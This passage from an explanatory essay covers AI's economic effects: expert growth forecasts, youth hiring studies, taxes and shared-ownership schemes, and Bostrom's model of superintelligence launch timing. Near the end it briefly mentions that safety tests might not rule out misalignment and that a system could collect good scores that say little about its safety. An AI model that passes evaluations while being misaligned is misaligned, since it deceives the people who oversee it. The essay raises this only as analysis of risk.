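In the new statement, Kapoor and colleagues also accept, as a sceptic might, that AI can't cure diseases quickly while clinical trials take years, but they ask whether computer simulation or new rules could shorten the trials. This makes the slow forecast less certain, because how long a bottleneck lasts depends partly on how hard people try to remove it.

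Another reason they doubt the fastest forecasts is that AI has improved most quickly at tasks where success is easy to check, such as writing code that passes a test. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on these tasks and on open-ended work, where someone has to decide what is worth doing and judge the result. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Much of what managers, teachers and civil servants do is similarly open-ended.

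### What economists and others forecast

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to quantify the economic effects. Its co-authors include Philip Trammell, who argued in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that capital owners would end up with nearly all income. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the team surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 people with excellent records in forecasting contests, and 401 members of the American public.

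The Forecasting Research Institute asked the respondents how advanced AI might be in 2030. In the moderate scenario, AI can do coding tasks that would take a person five days and write good novels, and robots can do basic jobs around the house. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms every software engineer and runs companies as well as a very able chief executive, and robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. Economists gave the moderate scenario a probability of 47% on average and the rapid one 14%. Their total for the two was 61%, compared with 62% for the AI experts, 59% for the public and 55% for the contest forecasters.

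The economists expected AI to improve a great deal but didn't expect the economy to change much. Their median forecast was growth of 2.5% a year, compared with the 1.7% to 2% that government agencies and private forecasters usually predict.

They then forecast what would happen if the rapid scenario came true:

- **Growth:** the economy grows by 3.5% a year. By 2050 it is 25% larger than in their main forecast. The growth forecast for all the experts together is about 4%.
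- **Work:** the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one falls from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030 and 55% in 2050. About half of the fall by 2050 is due to AI, which amounts to some 10 million jobs.
- **Wealth:** the richest tenth of Americans own 75% of the country's wealth in 2030 and 80% in 2050. They last owned that much in 1939.

The economists were very unsure about these figures. They thought there was an 80% chance that growth in 2050 would be between 1% and 7% a year, and the same chance that labour force participation would be between 45.5% and 61%. Even so, their central forecast is closer to the pessimists' view of wealth than to the optimists' view of growth.

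The economists' favourite policy was retraining for workers who lose their jobs, which 72% supported. In the rapid scenario, they expected it to raise labour force participation by one percentage point, or about 2.8 million people, which is less than a third of the fall they expected by 2030. They gave it only a 10% chance of becoming law. They were split on a universal basic income, with 37% for it and 38% against, and thought it would lower participation by two points. Only 14% supported guaranteed jobs, and 46% opposed a tax on computing power. They thought that spending about $120 billion a year to speed up AI research and infrastructure would add 0.2 points to growth, the same as retraining. The public was keener on broad programmes, with 48% for a basic income and 57% for guaranteed jobs. Retraining is useful only if there are still jobs to train for, so the economists' preference fits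 their forecast that most people will keep working.

### Why such strong AI produced such modest forecasts

A forecast of 3.5% growth is odd if it assumes robots that can do nearly every task in a factory. America last had a decade of growth above that rate from 1992 to 2001, without any such robots.

The economists noted that earlier technologies such as electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and that power stations, chip factories and data centres take years to build. They added that an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars and climate change could cancel out some of the gains. Several pointed out that no developed country has ever sustained growth above 10%.

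Bottlenecks could hold down growth in the whole economy as they do in a single company. Suppose an economy has 100 workers, and people want equal amounts of factory goods and personal care. Fifty workers make 50 units of goods and the other fifty provide 50 units of care. Machines then make factory workers 100 times as productive but don't help care workers. One worker can now make all the goods while the other 99 provide care, so people get 99 units of each. Total output has only about doubled, even though half of the economy became 100 times as productive. If this took 20 years, the economy would grow by about 3.5% a year.

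This explains slow growth well if AI leaves a large part of the economy untouched. But in the rapid scenario robots can do the care too. The remaining bottlenecks would be energy, land, raw materials, the time needed to build robots, and work that law or custom reserves for people. These could matter a lot in 2030, but the economists were also forecasting 2050, which would allow another 20 years for building. In Korinek and Suh's simulations of full automation, growth settles at 18% a year. At that rate an economy would be 27 times as large after 20 years, while at 3.5% it would only double.

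The economists probably see obstacles that such models leave out, and some of them probably didn't fully accept the scenario. A person asked to imagine a very strange economy may start from the usual 2% growth rate and adjust too little. The lack of any precedent for growth above 10% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because no country has ever had machines that could replace its workers. But people have often underestimated how long it takes to build things and change laws, and economists know that history better than most.

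An older survey of AI researchers shows a similar gap between ability and use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The researchers may have expected a 69-year delay, but their forecast for full automation deserves little weight because it had moved by 48 years, from 2164, in a single year.

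The economists also answered before most of the AI progress of 2026, including the rise in Claude's share of Anthropic's research from under 1% to 26%. AI may be able to do the moderate scenario's five-day coding tasks well before 2030, so the economists might now give the rapid scenario a higher probability.

If the experts doubled the probability of the rapid scenario from 14% to 28% and kept their other views, their expected growth would rise only from 2.5% to about 2.7%. Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed mainly about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive. Those who forecast the fastest growth expected AI to make major scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh every obstacle.

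### What has happened to young workers

If AI were already replacing people on a large scale, employment figures should show it. The best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), used payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job losses. But workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen behind in occupations exposed to AI, meaning those with many tasks that AI can do or help with. Their employment in these occupations was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with young people's employment in less exposed ones. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

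The gap came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals. It was concentrated in occupations where AI mostly replaces human tasks, while employment was steady or rising in those where AI mostly helps people do their work. Pay had hardly adjusted.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that these facts don't prove AI is the cause. The gap shrinks once they allow for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the payroll data. But the gap has kept growing, from about 15% in July 2025 to 19% a year later, according to Leng Mou (2026) in an essay for the Chinese business site Huxiu. He also argues that AI now does the searching, first drafts and spreadsheets that beginners used to learn from. If he is right, companies could be short of experienced staff in ten years, even if AI still needed people to supervise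 it.

French data point the same way. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations. Among people aged 21 to 29, permanent hires fell by 28% in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed between November 2022 and March 2026, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* (2026). The number of permanent contracts that ended also fell, by 23% and 6% respectively. When fewer people leave, employers have fewer jobs to fill, so total employment can stay steady while newcomers find it harder to get hired. Firms that used AI heavily employed about as many people as other firms.

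Other studies find less effect on employment. Statistics Canada saw little sign that AI was behind the fall in youth hiring, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) did not find the jump in unemployment among new US graduates that the head of the investment company BlackRock had feared for the summer of 2026, even when they counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking.

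These findings can all be true. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop wouldn't count as unemployed in Fairlie and Wu's figures, but she would add to the gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured. Together, the studies suggest that AI may be changing who gets hired while leaving the total number of jobs about the same. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this, but so would many people who expect a rapid transition, because in several models wages and employment hold up until machines can do most tasks.

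### Whether AI could speed up its own adoption

People who expect a rapid transition can reasonably answer the comparison with electricity by pointing out that an AI agent, unlike an electric motor, can do some of the work of reorganizing a business around itself. It can rewrite a company's old software, draft new procedures and answer the staff's questions at any hour. French firms complained of having too few uses for AI, but a capable agent could go through their accounts and correspondence and suggest some.

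New companies could also avoid having to reorganise old ones. Ten people with AI agents might start an insurance company that charges less than a rival with 400 employees, and the rival would have to change quickly or lose its customers. AI could help the new company with paperwork, but it couldn't provide the licence, the money to pay claims, or the trust of customers who want their homes insured.

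A gradual start doesn't show that the rest will be gradual. The blogger oliviahelens makes this criticism in *AI is Not Normal Technology*. She accepts that the effects may come slowly at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. If AI did 1% of a country's office work and its share doubled every year, it would do 8% after three years and 64% after six. An observer in the third year could conclude that nothing dramatic was happening.

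The rise in Claude's share of Anthropic's research shows that adoption can be this fast. But an AI company is about the easiest place for fast adoption, since its staff understand the tool, work on computers and don't need a regulator's permission to use it. A hospital or a tax office has fewer of these advantages. The reply is therefore strongest for software and other office work that customers can easily buy elsewhere, and much weaker for medicine, construction and government.

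Slow adoption might also only delay full automation. If full automation took 60 years, the arguments about who owns the machines would apply to today's children only near the end of their working lives. Their parents would have kept their wages, and so their power to strike, for most of that time.

### What would tell the two views apart

Better AI models alone won't settle the matter, because Kapoor and colleagues also expect rapid improvement. Sarma and colleagues suggest that people who expect slow progress should think again if AI completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. These are sensible tests of how fast AI is advancing, but both could be met while most hospitals and offices carried on much as before. Evidence about how people use AI would be more informative:

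| What to watch | If organisations set the pace | If AI speeds up its own adoption | What the 2026 evidence shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use inside firms | AI stays mostly in support work for many years | AI moves into production within two or three years | 14% of French firms using generative AI apply it mainly in production |
| Who loses work | Mainly beginners, as employers hire less | Experienced workers too, with falling pay | A gap for young Americans but not for experienced ones |
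| Open-ended work | People still choose the questions and judge the results | Experts accept work that AI planned and carried out alone | Reviewers rejected research papers by AI agents |
| Growth in rich countries | It stays below about 4% a year | It rises past 7% and keeps rising | Economists expect 2.5% in the United States |

Economic growth would be the clearest evidence of how fast the change is, but it would probably arrive last. Companies can spend years paying for computers and reorganisation before they produce more, so one year of slow growth would be weak evidence about the next five. The jobs and pay of experienced programmers may give an earlier sign, since AI is already good at much of their work and software companies can adopt it easily. If those companies still employ as many of them at similar pay several years after AI can do most of the coding, bottlenecks are stronger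 than believers in a rapid transition think. If their jobs and pay fall sharply within a year or two, other office workers will probably have less time to adjust than the history of electricity suggests.

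## Whether taxes and shared ownership could spread the gains

Slow adoption would give governments more time to decide who gets the gains from AI, but they would still have to decide. Khosla is hopeful about the result and Mowshowitz is not, though both think an automated economy could afford to keep everyone in comfort. They disagree about whether voters could make the owners pay for it. Other optimists and pessimists could also agree on the growth forecast and capital's share of income, and differ only about politics.

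### How large a payment could be

In the economists' rapid scenario, the American economy produces $54.7 trillion in 2050, compared with $43.7 trillion in their main forecast, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The difference is $11 trillion a year. The population should be about 364 million by then, judging by the figure for 2055 in CBO's *The Demographic Outlook* (2026), a projection by the Congressional Budget Office. An equal share of the extra output would be about $30,200 for every adult and child. If the government taxed part of it and paid the money out equally, people would get:

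| Tax rate on the extra output | Revenue | Payment per person | Payment to a family of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.1 trillion | $3,000 | $12,100 |
| 25% | $2.75 trillion | $7,600 | $30,200 |
| 50% | $5.5 trillion | $15,100 | $60,400 |
| 100% | $11 trillion | $30,200 | $120,900 |

These amounts seem to be in 2017 dollars, so in today's prices they would be around 30% larger.

No tax office could pick out the output that AI had added, so it would have to tax something broader at a lower rate. If the added output were a fifth of the economy, a 5% tax on all output would raise as much as a 25% tax on the added part. American governments now collect about a quarter of national output in tax and France collects more than two-fifths, so the United States could collect another 5% of output and still tax well below France's level. But most American federal revenue comes from taxes on pay,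 and that revenue would shrink relative to the economy if income moved from wages to capital.

The economists expect the richest tenth to hold 80% of wealth in this scenario. If the extra $11 trillion went to people in proportion to their wealth, each person in that tenth would gain about $242,000 a year on average, and everyone else about $6,700. If those gains were taxed at 25% and the revenue shared equally among everyone, the richest tenth would still gain about $189,000 each. Everyone else would gain $12,600, which is nearly double what they would get without the tax but not enough to replace a bookkeeper's salary.

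Under full automation, people would need far more support, and the economy could provide it more easily. At the 18% growth in Korinek and Suh's simulations, an economy of today's size would reach about $650 trillion in 20 years, and a tax of 1% of output would pay everyone about $18,000. Money would be tightest during the transition, when many people had lost their jobs but output had not yet grown much.

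### Taxing capital

Governments could raise the money in several ways:

| Instrument | What the government taxes or shares out | Who benefits | How owners could avoid it | Effect on investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital tax | Wealth, or the income from it | Everyone, if it pays for a basic income | Build the next factory abroad or hide assets | Less saving and slower growth |
| Tax on AI use | Tokens or computing power | People in the country where customers use the AI, if it taxes tokens | Underreport use or run models privately | Small if only consumers pay, larger if firms do |
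| Public wealth fund | Shares that the state holds | Citizens, through dividends or public services | Keep the best companies private | Small if the fund buys shares at market prices |
| Universal basic capital | Shares that each citizen holds | Each citizen directly | Move the company before it has to hand over shares | Depends on whether companies are paid for the shares |

Trammell and Patel favour a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital. They argue that under full automation almost nothing else would stop inequality from growing. The tax has to be worldwide because investors can move money to another country much more easily than people can move there themselves.

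They illustrate this with an investor who has equal amounts of capital in two countries. One country raises its tax, so she makes all her new investments in the other. If capital earns 5% a year, she has twice as much in the low-tax country after around a decade. At 20%, it would take a little over two years. Robot factories would also be freer to move because they wouldn't need a skilled workforce nearby.

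Large countries can pressure tax havens today. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. But havens are weak partly because they have few workers. In an automated economy, a haven that attracted enough capital might outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

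A capital tax would also slow growth more than it does now. Suppose capital earns 20% a year and its owners reinvest nine-tenths of their income, so the economy grows by 18% a year. If the government took 25% of that income and the people who received the money spent all of it, growth would fall to 13.5%. After 20 years the economy would be about 13 times its original size instead of 27 times. Trammell and Patel accept slower growth of this kind in order to limit inequality, and most people would probably be better off with a share of the smaller economy than with almost none of the larger one.

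Some taxes would do less damage. About half of what people bequeath is left over only because they died sooner than they had planned for, so taxing large inheritances should discourage saving less than taxing people while they are alive. A tax on land can't drive the land abroad, but land and other natural resources earn only about 5% of income. In the economists' rapid scenario, taxing away all of that income would pay for about $7,500 a person.

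A consumption tax with a constant rate doesn't discourage saving, because owners pay the same rate whenever they spend. Growiec and colleagues report that this makes the tax attractive while wages are losing ground but people still consume most of what the economy produces. But it raises little from a billionaire who reinvests nearly everything, and it leaves him with the influence his wealth brings.

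### Taxing the use of AI

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on the tokens that AI companies bill to their customers. At a rate of 10%, a company that charged a customer $1 would owe 10 cents in tax. The customer's country would collect the tax regardless of where the data centre was, so the company could not avoid it by moving the data centre.

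Companies could cheat by counting tokens differently, by misreporting the hidden ones a model uses while it reasons, or by claiming that a cheaper model did the work. Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud providers check the counts. If that failed, the tax office would charge a standard amount based on average use, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model. The first two methods don't yet work reliably. A firm could also download a free model and run it on its own computers, which would be hard to detect without a register of advanced chips.

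To protect investment, Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumers and exempt sales from one business to another. The exemption would leave much of the automation that worries them untaxed. An accountancy firm that replaced its bookkeepers with AI agents would pay no tax on them, while a student using a chatbot for homework would pay. Taxing business use would cover such firms, but it would also raise the cost of making other goods and services.

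Revenue from a token tax might not last either if income shifts from software to hardware, as Growiec and colleagues expect. The tax could reduce inequality early in the transition but raise very little by the end. A tax on computing power would be easier to audit, but a company that halved the computation needed for a job would halve its tax bill while replacing just as many workers.

Another proposal in their review is for governments to limit the number of robots and AI chips, auction permits to build them, and pay the proceeds to citizens. Companies would have to pay before building, which would make evasion harder. But the scheme would need close inspection and an agreement between rival countries, and the limit would deliberately slow growth.

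### Basic income and shared ownership

The effect of a basic income on inequality depends on who pays for it. If the government funded it by taxing wages, a nurse might help to support a shareholder. The payment also has to rise with the economy. At 18% growth, a fixed payment would lose half its value relative to average income about every four years. Growiec and colleagues therefore suggest linking the payment to total income from capital, though they expect owners of capital to lobby for a slower increase.

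Universal basic capital would give people a share of the assets, so their income would rise with profits without a new vote each year. One version in the review would require large companies to give some of their shares to a public fund, which would then give every citizen an equal stake. Each company's contribution could depend on its sales in the country, so it couldn't avoid contributing by moving its headquarters.

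Growiec and colleagues stress that people must not be able to sell their stakes. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992. Many people who needed cash sold theirs cheaply, and a small number of buyers ended up with much of the country's industry.

Shares also work as insurance. If AI takes over most work, they should pay well just as wages fall. If AI disappoints, they may be worth little, but most people will still have jobs. Buying enough shares would be difficult. To pay every American $7,600 a year from a 4% return, a fund would need about $69 trillion, or $190,000 a person. At a 20% return, it would need $38,000 a person.

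### Britain's slow rise in wages

Pessimists often cite Britain's early industrialisation as a case where workers waited decades for their share. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, named the period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s. From 1780 to 1840, a period longer than most working lives, output per worker rose by 46% but real wages rose by only 12%. Profits grew from about 20% of national income to over 40% by the middle of the 19th century. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

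Historians disagree about these figures. Gregory Clark estimates that wages grew faster and output more slowly, so that manual workers did better than the country as a whole. Allen finds Clark's figures unconvincing. Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, agrees that output per worker grew faster than what workers could buy with their pay, but finds that labour's share of income changed little. Pay roughly kept up with productivity when he measured it against the prices of the goods workers made, but lagged when he used the prices of what they bought. Crafts concludes that the Industrial Revolution is not a case of technology badly cutting labour's share.

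The reason wages eventually rose matters more for AI. Irwin and colleagues stress bargaining power, which suggests better institutions could shorten such a pause. Trade unions gained secure legal status in the 1870s, many working men got the vote in 1867 and 1884, and state pensions began in 1909. These changes probably helped workers keep and extend their gains, but wages had already started to rise. Allen's explanation fits the timing better. New machines made capital scarce and profits high, owners reinvested the profits, and by the mid-nineteenth century they had built enough capital for wages to rise with output.

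If Allen is right, the precedent is less comforting than it looks, because full automation would remove the process that ended the pause. More capital would no longer make workers scarce, so their share would depend almost entirely on institutions. Wages can lag for a long time even before full automation. *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* (Allen, 2021) finds that average real wages in Britain and America have also been flat since the 1970s.

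### What Alaska and Norway did with oil money

Alaska sold oil leases for $900 million in 1969 and soon spent the money. In 1976, the year before oil began to flow through Alaska's main pipeline, voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of mineral royalties into a permanent fund. The fund now holds over $80 billion. Since 1982 it has paid a yearly dividend to nearly every resident, including children, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) found that the dividend had no effect on total employment, though more people worked part-time.

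Norway taxes oil profits at 78% and puts its oil revenue into a fund that invests only abroad and owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. The government aims to spend about 3% of the fund a year, which pays for more than a fifth of its budget. The fund is worth over $300,000 per citizen, so 3% is more than $9,000 per citizen a year. The fund sends no cheques to citizens, who receive most of this money as services such as hospitals and schools.

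Both funds show that a democracy can save a windfall for decades and share the proceeds. But oil companies had to come to Norway for its oil and could still make money after paying 78% in tax. An AI company facing the same rate could build its next data centre somewhere else. Also, neither government asked its own richest citizens to give up most of their income.

### Whether the owners could refuse to pay

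The most serious objection to all these plans is that the people who would have to pay might have the power to refuse. In November 2026, about 52% of California voters rejected Proposition 40, a one-time tax of 5% on billionaires' wealth. The union behind the measure expected it to raise $100 billion. Opponents spent $378 million, less than half a cent for each dollar of tax they hoped to avoid. That was more than ten times as much as supporters spent, as Hwang (2026) reports in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked*.

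Money may not have decided the vote, since the Democratic governor and a large teachers' union also opposed the tax, and opponents warned that billionaires would leave and take their income tax with them. In the same election, Californians extended a higher tax on incomes above $371,000, and voters in Washington state kept a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). Voters can still tax the rich, but they seem to find it harder when the tax falls on the assets of a few people who can spend heavily and threaten to move. The owners of an automated economy would be in that position.

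Trammell and Patel think full automation could make redistribution easier while democracy lasts. Governments would no longer need high rewards to encourage hard work, and inherited fortunes seem less deserved than earned ones. They also suggest that people who weren't needed for production could keep some power because they could still do damage, such as with biological weapons. A *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author replied under their essay that such weapons threaten people much more than data centres, and that the threat would give a state a strong reason to control its population. The reply is convincing, and few citizens would want to depend on such a threat.

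The better answer to the objection is to make the rules before the transition, while people still have leverage. For example, a law passed now could tax AI profits only once they exceeded a very high level. It would cost owners little today, and people who doubt that AI will transform the economy would have little reason to oppose it. But a later government could repeal the law when profits approached that level.

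Alaska's experience shows that it matters which parts of a fund the law protects. The state's constitution protects the fund's savings, which have lasted, but not the dividend. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, to $1,022, and the state's highest court upheld the cut the next year. Legislators have argued over the amount ever since, and in 2025 it was $1,000.

Owners can also use binding rules. California's billionaires put a ban on future wealth taxes on the same ballot (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026, *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*). It passed narrowly, and only another public vote can undo it. Early rules can make sharing more likely, but whoever wins the early votes will write them. Shares that people already hold are probably the safest guarantee, because a government would have to take them away openly.

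### Countries that own little AI

A country whose firms rent AI from abroad can't tax the foreign owners' wealth. Growiec and colleagues point out that while the country as a whole lost income, inequality among its citizens might even fall, because the richest people in the economy would live elsewhere.

One advantage of a token tax is that a country could tax its own use of foreign AI, but this might not raise much. If a country of 50 million people spent $1 billion a year on foreign AI, a 10% tax would bring in $2 a person a year, and local customers might bear part of the cost through higher prices. Powerful countries could also retaliate. When European governments taxed the digital services of mostly American companies, the United States threatened them with tariffs. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries act together, which could work for a market as large as the European Union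 but would be harder for a group of poor countries.

The remaining option is for rich countries to share. If the United States taxed 25% of its extra $11 trillion and divided the money among the roughly 9.7 billion people expected to be alive in 2050, each would get about $280 a year. That is close to what GiveDirectly pays in its Kenyan trial, and it would make a large difference to the poorest people. But it would cut each American's payment from $7,600 to $280, and rich countries now give only about a third of 1% of their income in aid. Trammell and Patel call redistribution between countries an even more utopian hope than a global capital tax. A poor country would be safer if it owned foreign shares, as Norway does, but Norway bought its shares with oil money.

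## Whether speed makes the outcome better or worse

Governments need years to pass good laws on taxing and sharing wealth, which is a reason to prefer a slow transition. But about 170,000 people die every day. If advanced AI could prevent most of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to up to 62 million preventable deaths.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) starts from those deaths and asks when launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would benefit people alive today. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it. He thinks this comparison fits better than the Russian roulette one other writers have used, because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe.

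### How much risk people alive now might accept

The simplest version of his argument is a choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that after a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

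(1 − x) · 1400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%.

The general rule also counts how good life is. Let m0 be a person's yearly risk of death without superintelligence and m1 the risk after a successful launch. Let q0 and q1 be the value of a year of life before and after. If the yearly risk never changes, life expectancy is 1 divided by that risk, so here m0 is 1/40 and m1 is 1/1400. The years ahead are worth q0/m0 without a launch and (1 − x) · q1/m1 with one. Launching is better when

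x < 1 − (q0 · m1)/(q1 · m0)

Suppose AI adds only 20 years, so that people have 60 left instead of 40. Then m1 is 1/60, the fraction is 40/60, and the limit falls to 33%. If life also becomes twice as good, the fraction is 40/120 and the limit is 67%.

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
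| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The limit also depends on a person's age. If success added 20 years to every life, an 85-year-old with seven years left would gain from a launch with a risk of up to 74%, while a 20-year-old with 60 years left would gain only if the risk were no more than 25%. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. He adds that giving extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice do, would probably make the best launch date earlier.

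### How long to wait

In practice people can also launch AI later. Waiting gives researchers time to make it safer, but people keep dying in the meantime. Bostrom assumes in his model that safety work removes a fixed percentage of the remaining risk each year. Another year of waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of disaster by more than the chance that a person dies that year and misses a launch that would have succeeded.

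Suppose the risk of disaster is 20% and researchers can remove a tenth of it each year. The first year of waiting cuts the risk by two percentage points. It also carries a 2.5% chance of dying, which matters only in the 80% of cases where the launch would have gone well, so the loss is also two points. Because the gain and the loss are almost equal, the best wait in the model is just eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the first year cuts it by five points, the loss is little more than one point, and the best wait is over nine years.

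In symbols, let p0 be the starting risk and g the fraction of it that researchers remove each year, and let r = −ln(1 − g). The best waiting time is

t* = (1/r) · ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)]

If this is zero or negative, the best choice in the model is to launch at once. The formula also implies that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r), regardless of the initial risk.

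| Risk removed each year | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. When progress is very slow, waiting lowers the risk so little that people might as well accept it while they are still alive. When progress is very fast, researchers finish most of the safety work within a year or two. The longest waits come in between, when the risk starts high and falls slowly but steadily.

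Some of these results depend heavily on the assumptions. With a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 1% a year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch immediately. If people value future years 3% less for each year they have to wait, the best delay becomes 29 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, launching immediately is best again. With safety progress of 10% a year, the same changes only move the best delay between about 7 and 11 years. The advice to hurry is therefore least reliable when safety research is slow, which is also when a mistake would be most dangerous.

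The model also assumes too many deaths during a short delay. Its 2.5% annual risk of death would mean about 200 million deaths next year. The real number is less than a third of that because most people alive now are far from old age. At the real death rate, and with progress of 10% a year, the best time to launch would be when the risk from AI had fallen to about 6%, instead of 19%. That threshold would rise again as today's population aged.

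### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom doubts that safety research will advance at a steady pace. Until superintelligence is nearly ready, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once they have it, they can test it under controlled conditions and use its help. He assumes the risk would then fall at a rate of 70% a year for some weeks or months, 25% a year for about another year, and more slowly after that.

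Waiting is most useful just after the system exists and before anyone deploys it widely. Bostrom advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the technology quickly, then pausing before putting it to full use. In most of his scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. In some, he would even speed up the early stage to reach the point where waiting helps most.

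*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares early and late pauses and finds arguments for each. During a late pause, stronger models can make safety research more productive, and the findings have less time to go out of date. But a late pause can't prevent harm from dangerous steps developers have already taken, and the danger may have grown by then.

A late pause also requires safety tests that work. In one version of Bostrom's model, developers launch early if the system keeps passing safety tests and wait if it keeps failing. METR's reviewers could not confidently rule out misalignment in the much weaker models of 2026. If the tests are no better when superintelligence arrives, developers could spend the pause collecting good scores that are only weak evidence of safety. Company leaders would also have to be willing to wait after a bad result, even with an extremely valuable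 product ready to sell.

### What people care about besides their own years

Bostrom leaves future generations out of the calculation, although his earlier work did much to popularise the impersonal view, which counts them. This is partly why the paper upset the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who replied in *Full speed ahead!* He argues that readers will take the paper as a case for rushing, and he accuses Bostrom of preparing a convenient defence for when critics object, namely that he was only working out what one moral view implies.

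Bostrom says that the analysis supports no particular policy. He added in the LessWrong forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it might deserve some weight alongside others. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, objected that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled humanity's survival on tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments already behave more as if they cared about their living citizens than about everyone who might ever exist. This is a fairly accurate description of governments, but it doesn't show that they are right to behave this way.

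Even a little concern for later generations changes the result a great deal. One reader reran the model for people willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for those generations. With a starting risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, the launch moved from eight months away to eleven years away. The risk of extinction at launch fell from about 19% to about 6%, and people alive today could still expect about 1,000 more years on average. Someone who accepts all of Bostrom's medical assumptions can therefore favour a much longer wait without being especially selfless.

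People also have wishes about the present world that the model leaves out. Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, pointed out in the discussion that people want their children to be happy, the world to go on, and life to remain something they can understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours waiting and concern for elderly parents favours hurrying, so the two may roughly cancel out. He thought AI could help people understand the world by explaining it better. He planned to address the wish for humanity to continue in a separate analysis of extinction, which he had not written.

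Häggström thinks most people would refuse even a 1% risk of extinction in exchange for a thousand-year life. He may be wrong, since people accept small risks of death all the time. He also objects that the paper never mentions consent. A heart patient can refuse surgery and risks only their own life by accepting it, whereas a launch would put everyone at risk, including people who had said no. Häggström would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree. Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that a patient can use an analysis of the odds and still make the final decision. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but humanity has no procedure for making such a decision, and a few companies and governments could make it without asking anyone.

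### Who would get the extra years

The 97% figure depends mostly on the assumption that people would live for 1,400 years. Bostrom told readers that he chose this number somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy could rise even if the risk were high. Several readers asked why he gave so little attention to other ways of living longer. He agrees that these would matter. If people became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years without superintelligence, he thinks a launch 50 years from now might make sense, because most of them would still be alive to benefit. He models this case but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

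The simple rule also assumes that everyone gets the treatment. Suppose only a tenth of people do, and the rest still have 40 years left. Average life expectancy after a successful launch is then 176 years, and the rule allows a risk of up to 77%. Nine in ten people would face that risk without benefiting from the treatment. Bostrom discusses differences in age, health and income at length, but he treats the question of which countries and individuals would gain most from AI as outside the paper's scope.

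He counts only one kind of failure, in which everyone dies. A LessWrong reader argued that the powerful might succeed in controlling AI and use it to dominate everyone else permanently. The formula can include this as a lower q1, but then losing political freedom makes strangely little difference. If a dictator made every year of life half as good and kept people alive for 1,400 years, the acceptable risk would fall only from 97% to 94%. The calculation is therefore of little use for deciding how fast to go if the main fear is concentrated power.

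### Growth against the risk of extinction

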